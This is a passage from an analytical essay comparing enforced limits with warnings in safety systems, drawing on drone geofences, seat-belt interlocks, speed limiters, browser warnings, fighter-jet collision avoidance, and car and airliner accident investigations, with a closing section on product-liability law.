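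These figures don't show that the change was harmless either. If one report in ten involved a flight that the old software would have blocked, and such flights then doubled, that would add about 30 reports a quarter, much less than the difference between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. Many reports are also doubtful. When a United Airlines crew reported a possible drone near Newark in June 2026, the FAA and police found no evidence of one.

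Drone sightings over wildfires are more worrying. The US Forest Service recorded 218 over active fires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years together, DroneXL (2026) reported. But 184 of the 218 came from two Los Angeles fires that began before the US change. The other 34 still exceed the earlier national average of about 18 a year. The new warnings could explain the rise, but so could an increase in drones or fire crews who had started looking for them.

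DJI said in January 2025, at most about a year after the European change, that Europe had shown "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no data. In Germany, air traffic control registered 225 disruptions by drones in 2025, up from 161 in 2024. DFS's *Air traffic in Germany 2025* (2026), which gives these figures, suggests that new police detection equipment may explain the rise. The German Aerospace Center counted 116 full or partial airport closures in 2025 and 118 in 2024, The Insider reported. Disruptions then rose from 47 in the first four months of 2025 to 108 in the same months of 2026, according to osna.fm's *Drone Attacks Double at German Airports, Prompting Call for Stronger Airspace Security*. European officials suspect Russia of sending some of the drones, and DJI's software would hardly have stopped a saboteur. The German figures therefore neither confirm nor refute DJI's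 statement.

### A pilot who relied on the fence

On 9 January 2025, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over one of the Los Angeles fires and tore a hole in its wing, grounding it for about five days. DJI did not replace its geofences with advisories in the United States until four days after the collision, though DroneXL treats it as a test of the new policy. The pilot's lawyers cited his "reliance on the DJI Drone's geo fencing safeguard feature" and its failure, Courthouse News reported. But the feature may not have failed. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, points out that the firefighting aircraft seems to have stayed outside the temporary no-fly areas that day, in which case the drone had no boundary to enforce where they collided.

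A lawyer's plea for leniency is weak evidence of what someone was thinking. But the account is plausible, and it resembles Inagaki's finding that drivers came to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

It also shows why it helps to distinguish trust, acceptance and reliance. *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust roughly as the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Acceptance is willingness to have the system and leave it on. Reliance is leaving to the system something one would otherwise do oneself, such as checking a map of airspace restrictions. A commercial pilot tired of waiting for unlock codes might have trusted DJI's fence to stop the drone, and not accepted it for that reason. If his lawyers were right, the pilot in Los Angeles relied on the fence for something it could not do.

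### The seat-belt interlock

The United States had already moved from a block to a warning once, in cars. Regulators required most cars of the 1974 model year to have the interlock Brey described, which kept unbelted drivers from starting the engine. Models from just before that year had a buzzer and a warning light.

Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) observed drivers on the road for *Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock and Buzzer-Light Reminder Systems* (1975). About 59% of drivers in 1974 models, which had the interlock, wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models. Owners of new and one-year-old cars are probably much alike, so most of the difference must be due to the interlock. Lap and shoulder belts cut a front-seat occupant's risk of death by almost half, so this inexpensive device had a very large benefit.

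It also means that about four drivers in ten had defeated a hard limit or got around it by unbuckling after the engine started. Because the cars were new, Robertson could not observe how many more owners would have had a mechanic disable the limit by the third year.

In October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring interlocks or belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. Public anger at the interlock thus led regulators to lose the stronger kinds of warning as well. The cost model counts only a cost B for each false block, but the interlock's false blocks, together with the many correct ones that drivers resented, did further harm that extended to every later car. Congress did not allow manufacturers to use interlocks to meet the safety standard until 2012, and regulators still may not require them.

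Trust and reliance explain little of this. The interlock didn't take over any of the driver's tasks, so drivers had nothing to rely on it for. They rejected it because it interfered with something they did several times a day and sometimes stopped people who had done nothing wrong.

About one American in seven wore a seat belt in the early 1980s. After four decades of state laws, fines and publicity, more than nine in ten now do. Someone who always buckles up would hardly notice an interlock. The reaction in 1974 therefore shows how people respond to a block on something most of them do, but it's much weaker evidence about a block that affects a small minority.

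Recent seat-belt interlocks are also gentler. General Motors' "Buckle to Drive" feature, first offered for teenage drivers, keeps the car in park for up to 20 seconds if the driver is unbuckled, then lets the driver shift. David Kidd and Jeremiah Singer (2019) lent cars to people who did not always wear a belt. A reminder that kept sounding raised their belt use by about a third, roughly as much as an interlock that limited the car's speed. A persistent warning can apparently be as effective as a block, at least when obeying it takes two seconds and stops the noise.

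### Speed assistance

Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, but keeping to the speed limit takes time and, for some people, makes driving less fun. Intelligent speed assistance comes in three forms. An advisory system beeps, flashes or vibrates when the car goes over the limit. An overridable system holds the car back until the driver presses the accelerator hard or pushes a button. A mandatory system holds the car back and gives the driver no way to override it.

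Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (2005) that mandatory systems in all British cars would prevent about 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones. If the system also lowered the limit in bad weather and heavy traffic, the figures would rise to 36% and 59%. These predictions are based on the known relationship between speed and crashes, and assume that drivers do not make up for lost time in other ways, such as by overtaking less carefully or paying less attention.

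Field trials have mostly tested the milder forms. The Swedish road administration ran the largest trial around 2000, with about 5,000 vehicles in four towns, and concluded that road injuries could fall by about a fifth if everyone had such a system. In a later British trial, Carsten and colleagues gave 79 drivers cars with a speed limiter they could override. Each driver had the car for six months, with the limiter off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last.

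Drivers in the British trial exceeded the limit less while the limiter was on and largely went back to their old speeds afterwards. This reversal is better evidence that the limiter caused the change than a before-and-after comparison would be, because the weather or the price of petrol might change when researchers switch a limiter on but is unlikely to change back when they switch it off. The reversal also shows that drivers in general did not learn to drive more slowly from using the limiter.

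The drivers who overrode the limiter most often tended to be those who most liked to speed. An overridable limit therefore has the least effect on the most dangerous drivers. It works well for drivers who speed by accident, but a warning beep would also work well for them.

People say they would accept more forceful systems less readily than warnings, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. In a 2024 IIHS survey of about 1,800 American drivers, more than 60% would find an audible and visual warning acceptable when they exceeded the speed limit. About half would not mind a system that made the accelerator harder to press or automatically held the speed down.

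The survey asked people to imagine a system, and people tend to imagine one that works. Their answers may not reflect how they would react if their car read the 30 mph sign on a side road while they were on a motorway. A survey can't establish how many of them would switch the system off after a month, or whether the half who accept a limiter include many who drive at 90 mph.

The European Union chose a mild version. Every new car sold there since July 2024 has speed assistance that comes on with the engine, but the driver can override it with the accelerator or switch it off for the trip. Carmakers can also meet the rule with a sound or a vibration alone. Drivers who don't want the system have to reject it on every journey, which is a slight deterrent, but a regular speeder will soon do it without thinking.

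Stricter limits have been adopted where someone other than the driver decides. New York City began fitting speed limiters to its own vehicles in 2022. The driver can press a button to override the limiter for a few seconds. In an evaluation by the US Department of Transportation, time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by about 64%. The city could see how its employees drove, so monitoring may explain some of the fall.

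Several American states have passed laws on speed limiters for drivers with serious speeding records. Virginia's took effect in July 2026, and Washington State's follows in 2029. The usual penalty is losing one's licence, but many people who have lost theirs drive anyway. A limiter is less restrictive than losing a licence and harder to ignore. Breath-test interlocks for drink-drivers, a fair precedent, cut repeat offences by roughly two-thirds while installed, but most of the effect disappears after removal, much as it did with the British limiters.

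Whether people accept an enforced limit depends on the alternative. Convicted drivers compare a limiter with not being able to drive, whereas law-abiding drivers compare it with driving as usual.

### Browser security warnings

Browser makers can observe how people respond to warnings on a far larger scale than hospitals or car laboratories can. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings after which the user continued to the site. This is the opposite of the heeding rate.

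| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

More than three-quarters of users turned back from a site that the browser labelled as malicious. These figures contradict the view, which many researchers had taken from earlier laboratory studies, that people ignore security warnings almost regardless of their content.

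Certificate warnings did much worse, probably in part because they were so often wrong. A certificate is the file that proves a site's identity. An error may mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but it usually has a more ordinary cause. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (2017), Mustafa Acer and colleagues at Google examined over 300 million certificate errors from Chrome. More than half came from a problem with the user's own device or network, such as a computer clock set to the wrong date. Users who continue past this warning on a familiar site are usually right to do so.

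Akhawe and Felt also found that Chrome users clicked through more common certificate errors faster than rarer ones, which suggests habituation. Chrome may have made this worse by asking users again about sites they had already accepted, whereas Firefox remembered their decision by default. Click-through rates count every warning, including repeat warnings to the same person, so these repeats account for part of the gap between the browsers.

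Design explains some of the remaining gap between Chrome and Firefox. Felt and colleagues (2014) tested several versions of the warning in Chrome, and one that copied Firefox's closed part of the gap. They then redesigned the warning completely for *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The new version used plainer words, made the safe choice a bright button and hid the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". Nearly 30% more of all users chose safety. The researchers also wanted people to understand the threat, but the new warning didn't achieve this. Most of the improvement came from what they called opinionated design, which makes one choice easier to find than the other.

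The users behaved more safely without knowing much more than before, which is awkward for anyone who values warnings because they inform people. The new page worked less by informing users, as Mill's label on a bottle of poison would, and more by making the unsafe choice harder.

For some sites, browsers block insecure connections instead of only warning the user. A site can use a standard called HTTP Strict Transport Security (2012) to require browsers to connect to it securely. Under the standard, browsers should give the user no option to continue if the site's certificate fails. A bank's customer can't tell whether the failure comes from an attack or a clerical error, and will usually guess that it's an error because it usually is. Under the cost model, blocking is better in this case because the harm is large and users can't separate true warnings from false ones.

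The site's owner makes the decision in advance and also bears most of the harm from false blocks. A shop that lets its certificate expire loses every customer until it renews it. The owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent false blocks and the means to do so, which DJI's blocked pilots never had. Chrome also has an undocumented bypass for developers testing their own sites. The user types a phrase on the error page, which has no text box. Google has changed the phrase before, after too many people had learned the old one.

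Telemetry cannot show how many people a warning saved, because it doesn't distinguish a user who leaves a safe site from one who avoids a malicious one. Nor does it distinguish someone who continues by mistake from someone who knows that the hotel's network always causes this error. Robert Reeder and colleagues (2018) asked over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about their decisions just after each had seen a real warning. Many who continued said that they knew the site and trusted it. They were relying on the site's reputation rather than ignoring the browser, but that reputation doesn't protect them if someone is impersonating the site.

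### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up, concentrate on a target for too long, or black out in a hard turn. Warnings had existed for decades, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to one. Since 2014, the US Air Force has therefore equipped F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls.

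The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. A conscious pilot can override it at any time.

In 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive at full power. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover, but he did not answer. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness during the climb. Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, has credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The number is small, but each case is convincing because flight recorders show where the aircraft was heading and that the pilot was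 not correcting its course. Before-and-after crash rates would be much harder to interpret, since fighters crash rarely and for many reasons.

The engineers followed three rules, in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground, and a pilot whose aircraft pulled up in the middle of an attack would switch the system off. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If the pilot hasn't done so by then, that is good evidence that something is wrong.

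Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas left out this advantage, which makes false alarms rare. Because the system delays its pull-up, it will fail to prevent some crashes that an earlier one would have prevented. The designers accepted that so that pilots would leave the system on.

Pilots' opinions suggest that this trade-off was worthwhile. Nhut Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that most trusted and welcomed the system, while keeping what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. Hearing about pilots it had saved raised their trust. When it malfunctioned, they tended to blame a piece of hardware rather than the idea behind the system. They also did not think that an activation would harm a pilot's reputation, which had been a concern in a profession that prizes skill.

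Interviews like these measure trust and acceptance, but they measure reliance only indirectly. A pilot who flies a little lower because of the system may not notice, and would have reasons not to tell a researcher working with the Air Force. Ho and colleagues did find a hint of such reliance. As an activation approaches, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other, and the researchers thought this cue might change how pilots fly. The cue could help a pilot avoid a needless activation, but it also shows how much closer to the ground the pilot can go before the aircraft intervenes. A pilot who used it to decide how low to fly would be using a last-resort system as a routine flying aid.

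The F-16 pilots accepted a system that takes over the controls, while the drivers of 1974 would not accept one that delayed starting the car. The drivers in Inagaki's simulator made much the same distinction between braking and changing lanes. Auto GCAS almost always acts as the pilot would want, although automatic protections in other aircraft have misfired, sometimes fatally. Most pilots will never feel Auto GCAS intervene during their careers, which helps explain why they accept it but also limits how much their trust can rest on their own experience.

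## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure almost second by second. Some accidents happened because no limit stopped a system from working in conditions its maker had not intended, and the best-documented of these involve cars. In other accidents, an automatic protection acted on false data and itself created the danger. The best-documented cases of this kind involve airliners.

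### Autopilot on roads with cross traffic

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the probable cause was that the lorry driver failed to give way and the Tesla driver was not paying attention. The board added that Autopilot's design had contributed, because it let him ignore the road for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against.

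The NTSB then asked Tesla and five other carmakers to confine such systems to the conditions they had designed them for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that they did. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a pattern of defects. By early 2020 the other five carmakers had described what they were doing, but Tesla had not answered, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

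In March 2019 a very similar crash happened at Delray Beach, on the Florida road with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. A lorry pulled out of a farm's private drive without stopping, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit it at 68 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither the driver nor the car reacted. The NTSB thought this crash might not have happened if NHTSA had acted on its request. (Another Autopilot crash in Florida that spring, in Key Largo, led to a lawsuit against Tesla.)

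Tesla argued that drivers decide where to use Autopilot, and told the NTSB that it was safe "on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remains attentive". This claim has some merit, since the NTSB itself thought that attentive drivers would have had time to react in both the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as they come to trust it. The NTSB wrote that by relying on drivers' constant attention and good judgement, Tesla had created a system "designed to fail".

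The NTSB can only make recommendations. In October 2021 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had not responded to its recommendations after four years. She also objected that Tesla was letting customers try its more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads before fixing the problems behind the earlier crashes (Krisher, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, 2021). In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall two million cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, but Autosteer still works on unsuitable roads.

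### Crashes on the right kind of road

A limit on road type would not have prevented the crash that led to the NTSB's 2020 report. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot drifted out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, died. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the NTSB thought the driver would most likely have survived if the state had replaced the cushion in time.

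Ford's BlueCruise steers, controls the speed, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways as long as they keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes eight days apart in early 2024. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford doing about 75 mph at night hit a car stopped in the middle lane and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford went through a 45 mph work zone at 72 mph and hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. Both Fords were in hands-free mode, and neither the Fords nor their drivers braked before impact.

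The table adds a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, which the NTSB also investigated.

| Crash | Was the type of road suitable? | What the car hit | What the driver was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 (Tesla) | No | A lorry turning across the road | Not paying attention |
| Culver City, 2018 (Tesla) | Yes | A parked fire engine | Distracted |
| Mountain View, 2018 (Tesla) | Yes | The end of a barrier | Probably playing a phone game |
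| Delray Beach, 2019 (Tesla) | No | A lorry leaving a driveway | Not paying attention |
| San Antonio, 2024 (Ford) | Yes | A stationary car | Looking at the car's screen, probably for directions |
| Philadelphia, 2024 (Ford) | Yes, but in a work zone | Two stationary cars | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |

In all six of these crashes, the driver was not paying attention to the road, and keeping the systems off unsuitable roads could have prevented two of them. This suggests that inattention is the larger problem, but the count understates the benefit of road limits. Ford already restricts hands-free driving to suitable roads, so its two crashes could only have happened there.

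### What Ford restricted and what it left to drivers

Ford used hard limits for some things and relied on the driver for others. The table describes the 2022 model in both crashes.

| | What Ford enforced in hands-free mode | What it left to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Road | It worked only on mapped highways with entry and exit ramps. | Drivers could use a hands-on mode on most roads with lane markings. |
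| Speed | The top cruising speed was 80 mph. | Drivers could speed. A feature that followed the speed limit was optional, and they could set it up to 20 mph over. |
| Work zones | It usually switched off if lanes closed or narrowed. | Drivers could otherwise go hands-free, even where the speed limit was lower. |
| Automatic emergency braking | It came on every time the car started. | Drivers could switch it off and keep using BlueCruise. |
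| Attention | The car gave an alert after five seconds of looking away, and eventually slowed down. | A glance at the road of a fifth of a second reset the timer. |

The NTSB praised the limit on road type because it does not depend on drivers following instructions. It was less satisfied with the hands-on mode, which has no such limit and can cruise at up to 113 mph. Tesla likewise enforces a road-type limit only for its more advanced feature, Navigate on Autosteer.

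Ford's road limit did not cover an important weakness in the sensors. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in BlueCruise does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the system may mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily on a motorway is dangerous. This is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but it meant that drivers could go hands-free at speeds where the cruise control would not slow down for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold, so it is hard to hold drivers responsible for judging the risk.

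Emergency braking, a separate system, did not help either. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it at night and at motorway speed. In Philadelphia, the radar and camera system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact but did not classify it as a definite threat. The NTSB criticised the switch that lets drivers turn emergency braking off, but neither driver had done so, and the switch contributed to neither crash.

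Speed contributed to the Philadelphia crash. The board concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Ford's optional speed feature can't have been on, because the car was going more than 20 mph over the limit. Even with it on, the driver could have set the car to drive 65 mph through the work zone.

In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make BlueCruise work only with emergency braking on and to allow less speeding. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. It also repeated a request that NHTSA require new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The drunk-driving requirement would be a much stricter hard limit than keeping BlueCruise off, because it could stop someone from driving at all. The moral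 case for it is also stronger, because drunk drivers endanger other people and judge the risk poorly.

Ford replied that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor, ArcaMax reported. The company promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The NTSB's complaint was about the design, so the absence of equipment failures doesn't address it. The point about alcohol applies better to the Philadelphia crash than to the San Antonio one, where the impaired driver was in the stationary car. In Ford's favour, there is a limit to what a warning or a block can do about a drunk driver who speeds while holding a phone. Homendy said that the crashes would have happened even with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, according to Shepardson of Reuters, who also reported that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise under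 way.

### Monitoring the driver

A Level 2 system depends on a driver watching the road, so the driver's attention is arguably part of its operating envelope. To enforce that part, the car must detect whether the driver is paying attention. The Teslas in the earlier crashes did this by sensing force on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of where someone is looking. Before the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the car sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

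Ford's camera, mounted on the steering column, follows the driver's eyes and head. The NTSB considers this an improvement, but the system failed to detect that either driver was inattentive in the moments before they crashed. In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's screen. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds each. Each of these glances restarted the five-second timer, and the system classified him as attentive throughout.

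In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver facing the windscreen. She was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car, and whenever he looked at a phone held there, the system recorded him as looking at the road.

The European safety programme Euro NCAP already has stricter rules. For its top ratings, it requires cars to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard would probably have given him an extra alert.

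The Ford alerted its driver twice, 29 and eight seconds before the crash. He evidently looked up each time and then went back to the screen, so he might not have heeded another warning for long. The board asked Ford for earlier and better alerts, which should help drivers who don't realise how long they have been looking away. A lockout like Tesla's strikeouts seems more promising for someone who responds to every alert with a quick glance, as long as the car hands back control safely.

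Frequent alerts may also lose their effect. In one study that the NTSB cites, drivers using a hands-on system took their hands off the wheel long enough to trigger a warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers who get warnings this frequently have probably learned the minimum they must do to silence them.

### Flight limits at Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft makers have disagreed about enforced limits since the 1980s. Airbus uses hard limits on the A320 and its later airliners. The pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers do not let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity. They also limit its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing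 has traditionally used soft limits. Its 777 and 787 resist dangerous manoeuvres by making the controls heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the limit.

The main argument for Airbus's approach is that a pilot in an emergency can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how far is safe. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines in 2009 and came down in the Hudson River, the captain could do this with no risk of stalling. But the software also weakened some of his nose-up commands in the last seconds, so both sides can cite this flight.

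Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. The pilots pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, twice what an Airbus would normally allow, and landed the damaged aircraft. But a limit on bank angle might have prevented the roll.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down. People and loose objects hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew then landed at a nearby airfield.

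The aircraft had three units that measured its motion and the air around it. One had begun to send brief false readings, including an angle of attack of about 50 degrees when the true figure was only a few degrees. The flight computers compared the units' readings and normally ignored a brief false one by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another false reading arrived just as that time ran out, the computers could accept it. They then treated the aircraft as close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

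Like a car that wrongly keeps Autosteer off, the A330 applied a hard limit because of bad data, and the user could not overrule it at that moment. When the captain pulled back on his sidestick, nothing happened at first. But the A330's protection moved the aircraft, whereas a car that keeps Autosteer off leaves the driver to steer. Needless emergency braking is therefore a much closer parallel.

Comparing several sensors reduces this risk but does not remove it. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third, which was working, and put the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. After consulting engineers on the ground, the pilots regained normal control by switching off part of the system that supplied the data. Users can therefore, in effect, override a hard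 limit by disconnecting its detector, if they know how and have time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

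On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157.

Like a geofence with a wrong map, MCAS treated a normal situation as one outside the limits. But MCAS moved the aircraft towards the ground, so a false alarm could kill everyone on board rather than just cause inconvenience. In the cost model, B was as large as L. Unlike a geofence, MCAS was also not a hard limit. Pilots could oppose it with switches on the control column or cut power to the motor that moved the tailplane. A different Lion Air crew had cut the power on the same aircraft the previous evening and landed safely.

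An override is of little use to people who don't know what they are overriding. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that crews would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds. The NTSB later found that Boeing had tested this assumption without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the tailplane motor, but at their speed the backup hand wheel was too hard to turn.

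Boeing's fix in effect gave MCAS its own operating limits. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The 737 MAX crashes are therefore a strong argument against letting software act on one unchecked sensor. They are hardly an argument against systems that shut themselves off, since MCAS would have been much safer if it had done so.

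### Handing back control in flight

Declining partway through a task can also be dangerous. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers no longer had reliable data, so the autopilot switched off and the aircraft went into a mode without stall protection, as Airbus had designed it to do. One of the pilots, startled and confused, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

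The aircraft had lost its stall protection when the crew needed it, and could only warn them. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they never responded effectively. On Qantas flight 72, also an A330, the stall protection acted on false data and put the aircraft into a dive that injured people.

BlueCruise could similarly surprise a driver who was looking at a screen if the lane markings disappeared and the system switched off at 75 mph.

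### Mechanisms without rates

A single good investigation can prove that a failure is possible. Investigators have a record of a distracted man whom Ford's system classified as attentive, which shows that its attention timer can be fooled. Designers can fix that fault without knowing how often it occurs.

Deciding between blocking and warning also requires crash rates, which crash reports rarely supply. NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use shortly beforehand. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Much of the gap is probably due to how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars usually report them to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Carmakers don't have to report how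 many miles people drive with the systems on, so nobody can turn the counts into comparable rates.

There is better evidence on whether such systems help at all. The NTSB cites an IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates. The Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026) reports that Homendy, at the hearing on the Ford crashes, called hands-free systems convenient but said they don't improve safety. If that is right, a driver loses little safety when a limit keeps the system off, even by mistake. But the IIHS study did not compare systems that enforce their limits with systems that only warn.

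Aviation has better figures because airlines log their flying hours. The ATSB found that the fault on Qantas flight 72 had caused such a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian crash came three months after the estimate. These figures measure the harm that faulty protections cause but don't count the accidents that working ones prevent.

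Investigators almost never examine the accidents that an enforced limit prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ford's road limit has stopped a million attempts to go hands-free on unsuitable roads, and that one in 200,000 would have ended in a death. The limit would have saved five people, and nobody would know who they were. The crashes that automatic ground-collision avoidance has prevented in fighter jets are a rare exception.

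Accident files are biased against whichever design a company has chosen. If the system only warns users, the files record the people who ignored the warning and crashed, but not those who heeded it. If the system blocks actions, the files record the harm from mistaken blocks, but not the accidents that blocking prevented.

Carmakers could collect some of the missing data. The NTSB wants crash recorders to log when a car has refused to switch a system on, but these recorders save data only when there is a crash. Ford's main programme for collecting driving data from BlueCruise cars covers only the roads where hands-free driving is allowed, so it misses the roads where the limit blocks it. If Ford also counted refused attempts on those roads and checked how the trips ended, it could at least learn how often the limit blocks drivers and whether those who steer by hand instead finish their trips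 safely.

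## Court cases and legal rules

Under product law, a maker should first design a danger out, then add guards against whatever is left, and rely on warnings only for what remains after that.

In the United States, most product liability law comes from court decisions, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises in its Restatements. Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. An inadequate warning is a separate kind of defect. According to comment l on that section, a maker who can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment explains that users may never receive a warning, may be inattentive, or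 may have little motivation to follow it. If no safer design is reasonable, a good warning is normally enough.

The previous Restatement, from 1965, let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning. The newer rule looks more realistic, given an experiment in which professional testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act sets the same order for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and then inform the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them.

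Neither rule requires a hard limit in every case. A car can look up the type of road it is on, so blocking Autosteer on farm roads is feasible. But no detector can recognise every medical question that a chatbot will get wrong, so for some of those questions a warning may be the most the law can require.

### Foreseeable misuse and the risk-utility test

A maker can't escape liability just by showing that the customer ignored the instructions. Florida's courts, for example, use two tests for a defective design, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, which is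 close to the Restatement's, the question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks.

The risk-utility test weighs much the same things as the cost model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a road restriction would stop a carmaker's customers from taking five million assisted trips a year, each worth a dollar to them, and would prevent two deaths a year. US transport officials value preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the restriction's benefit would be over five times its $5 million cost. If it prevented only one death every ten years, the cost would exceed the benefit. In court, the plaintiff has to prove such a case with expert evidence, and jurors who have just heard about a death may find it hard to judge how likely it seemed beforehand.

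Florida law does not require makers to choose the safest possible design or insure the public against every foreseeable accident, since almost any product can injure someone who misuses it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

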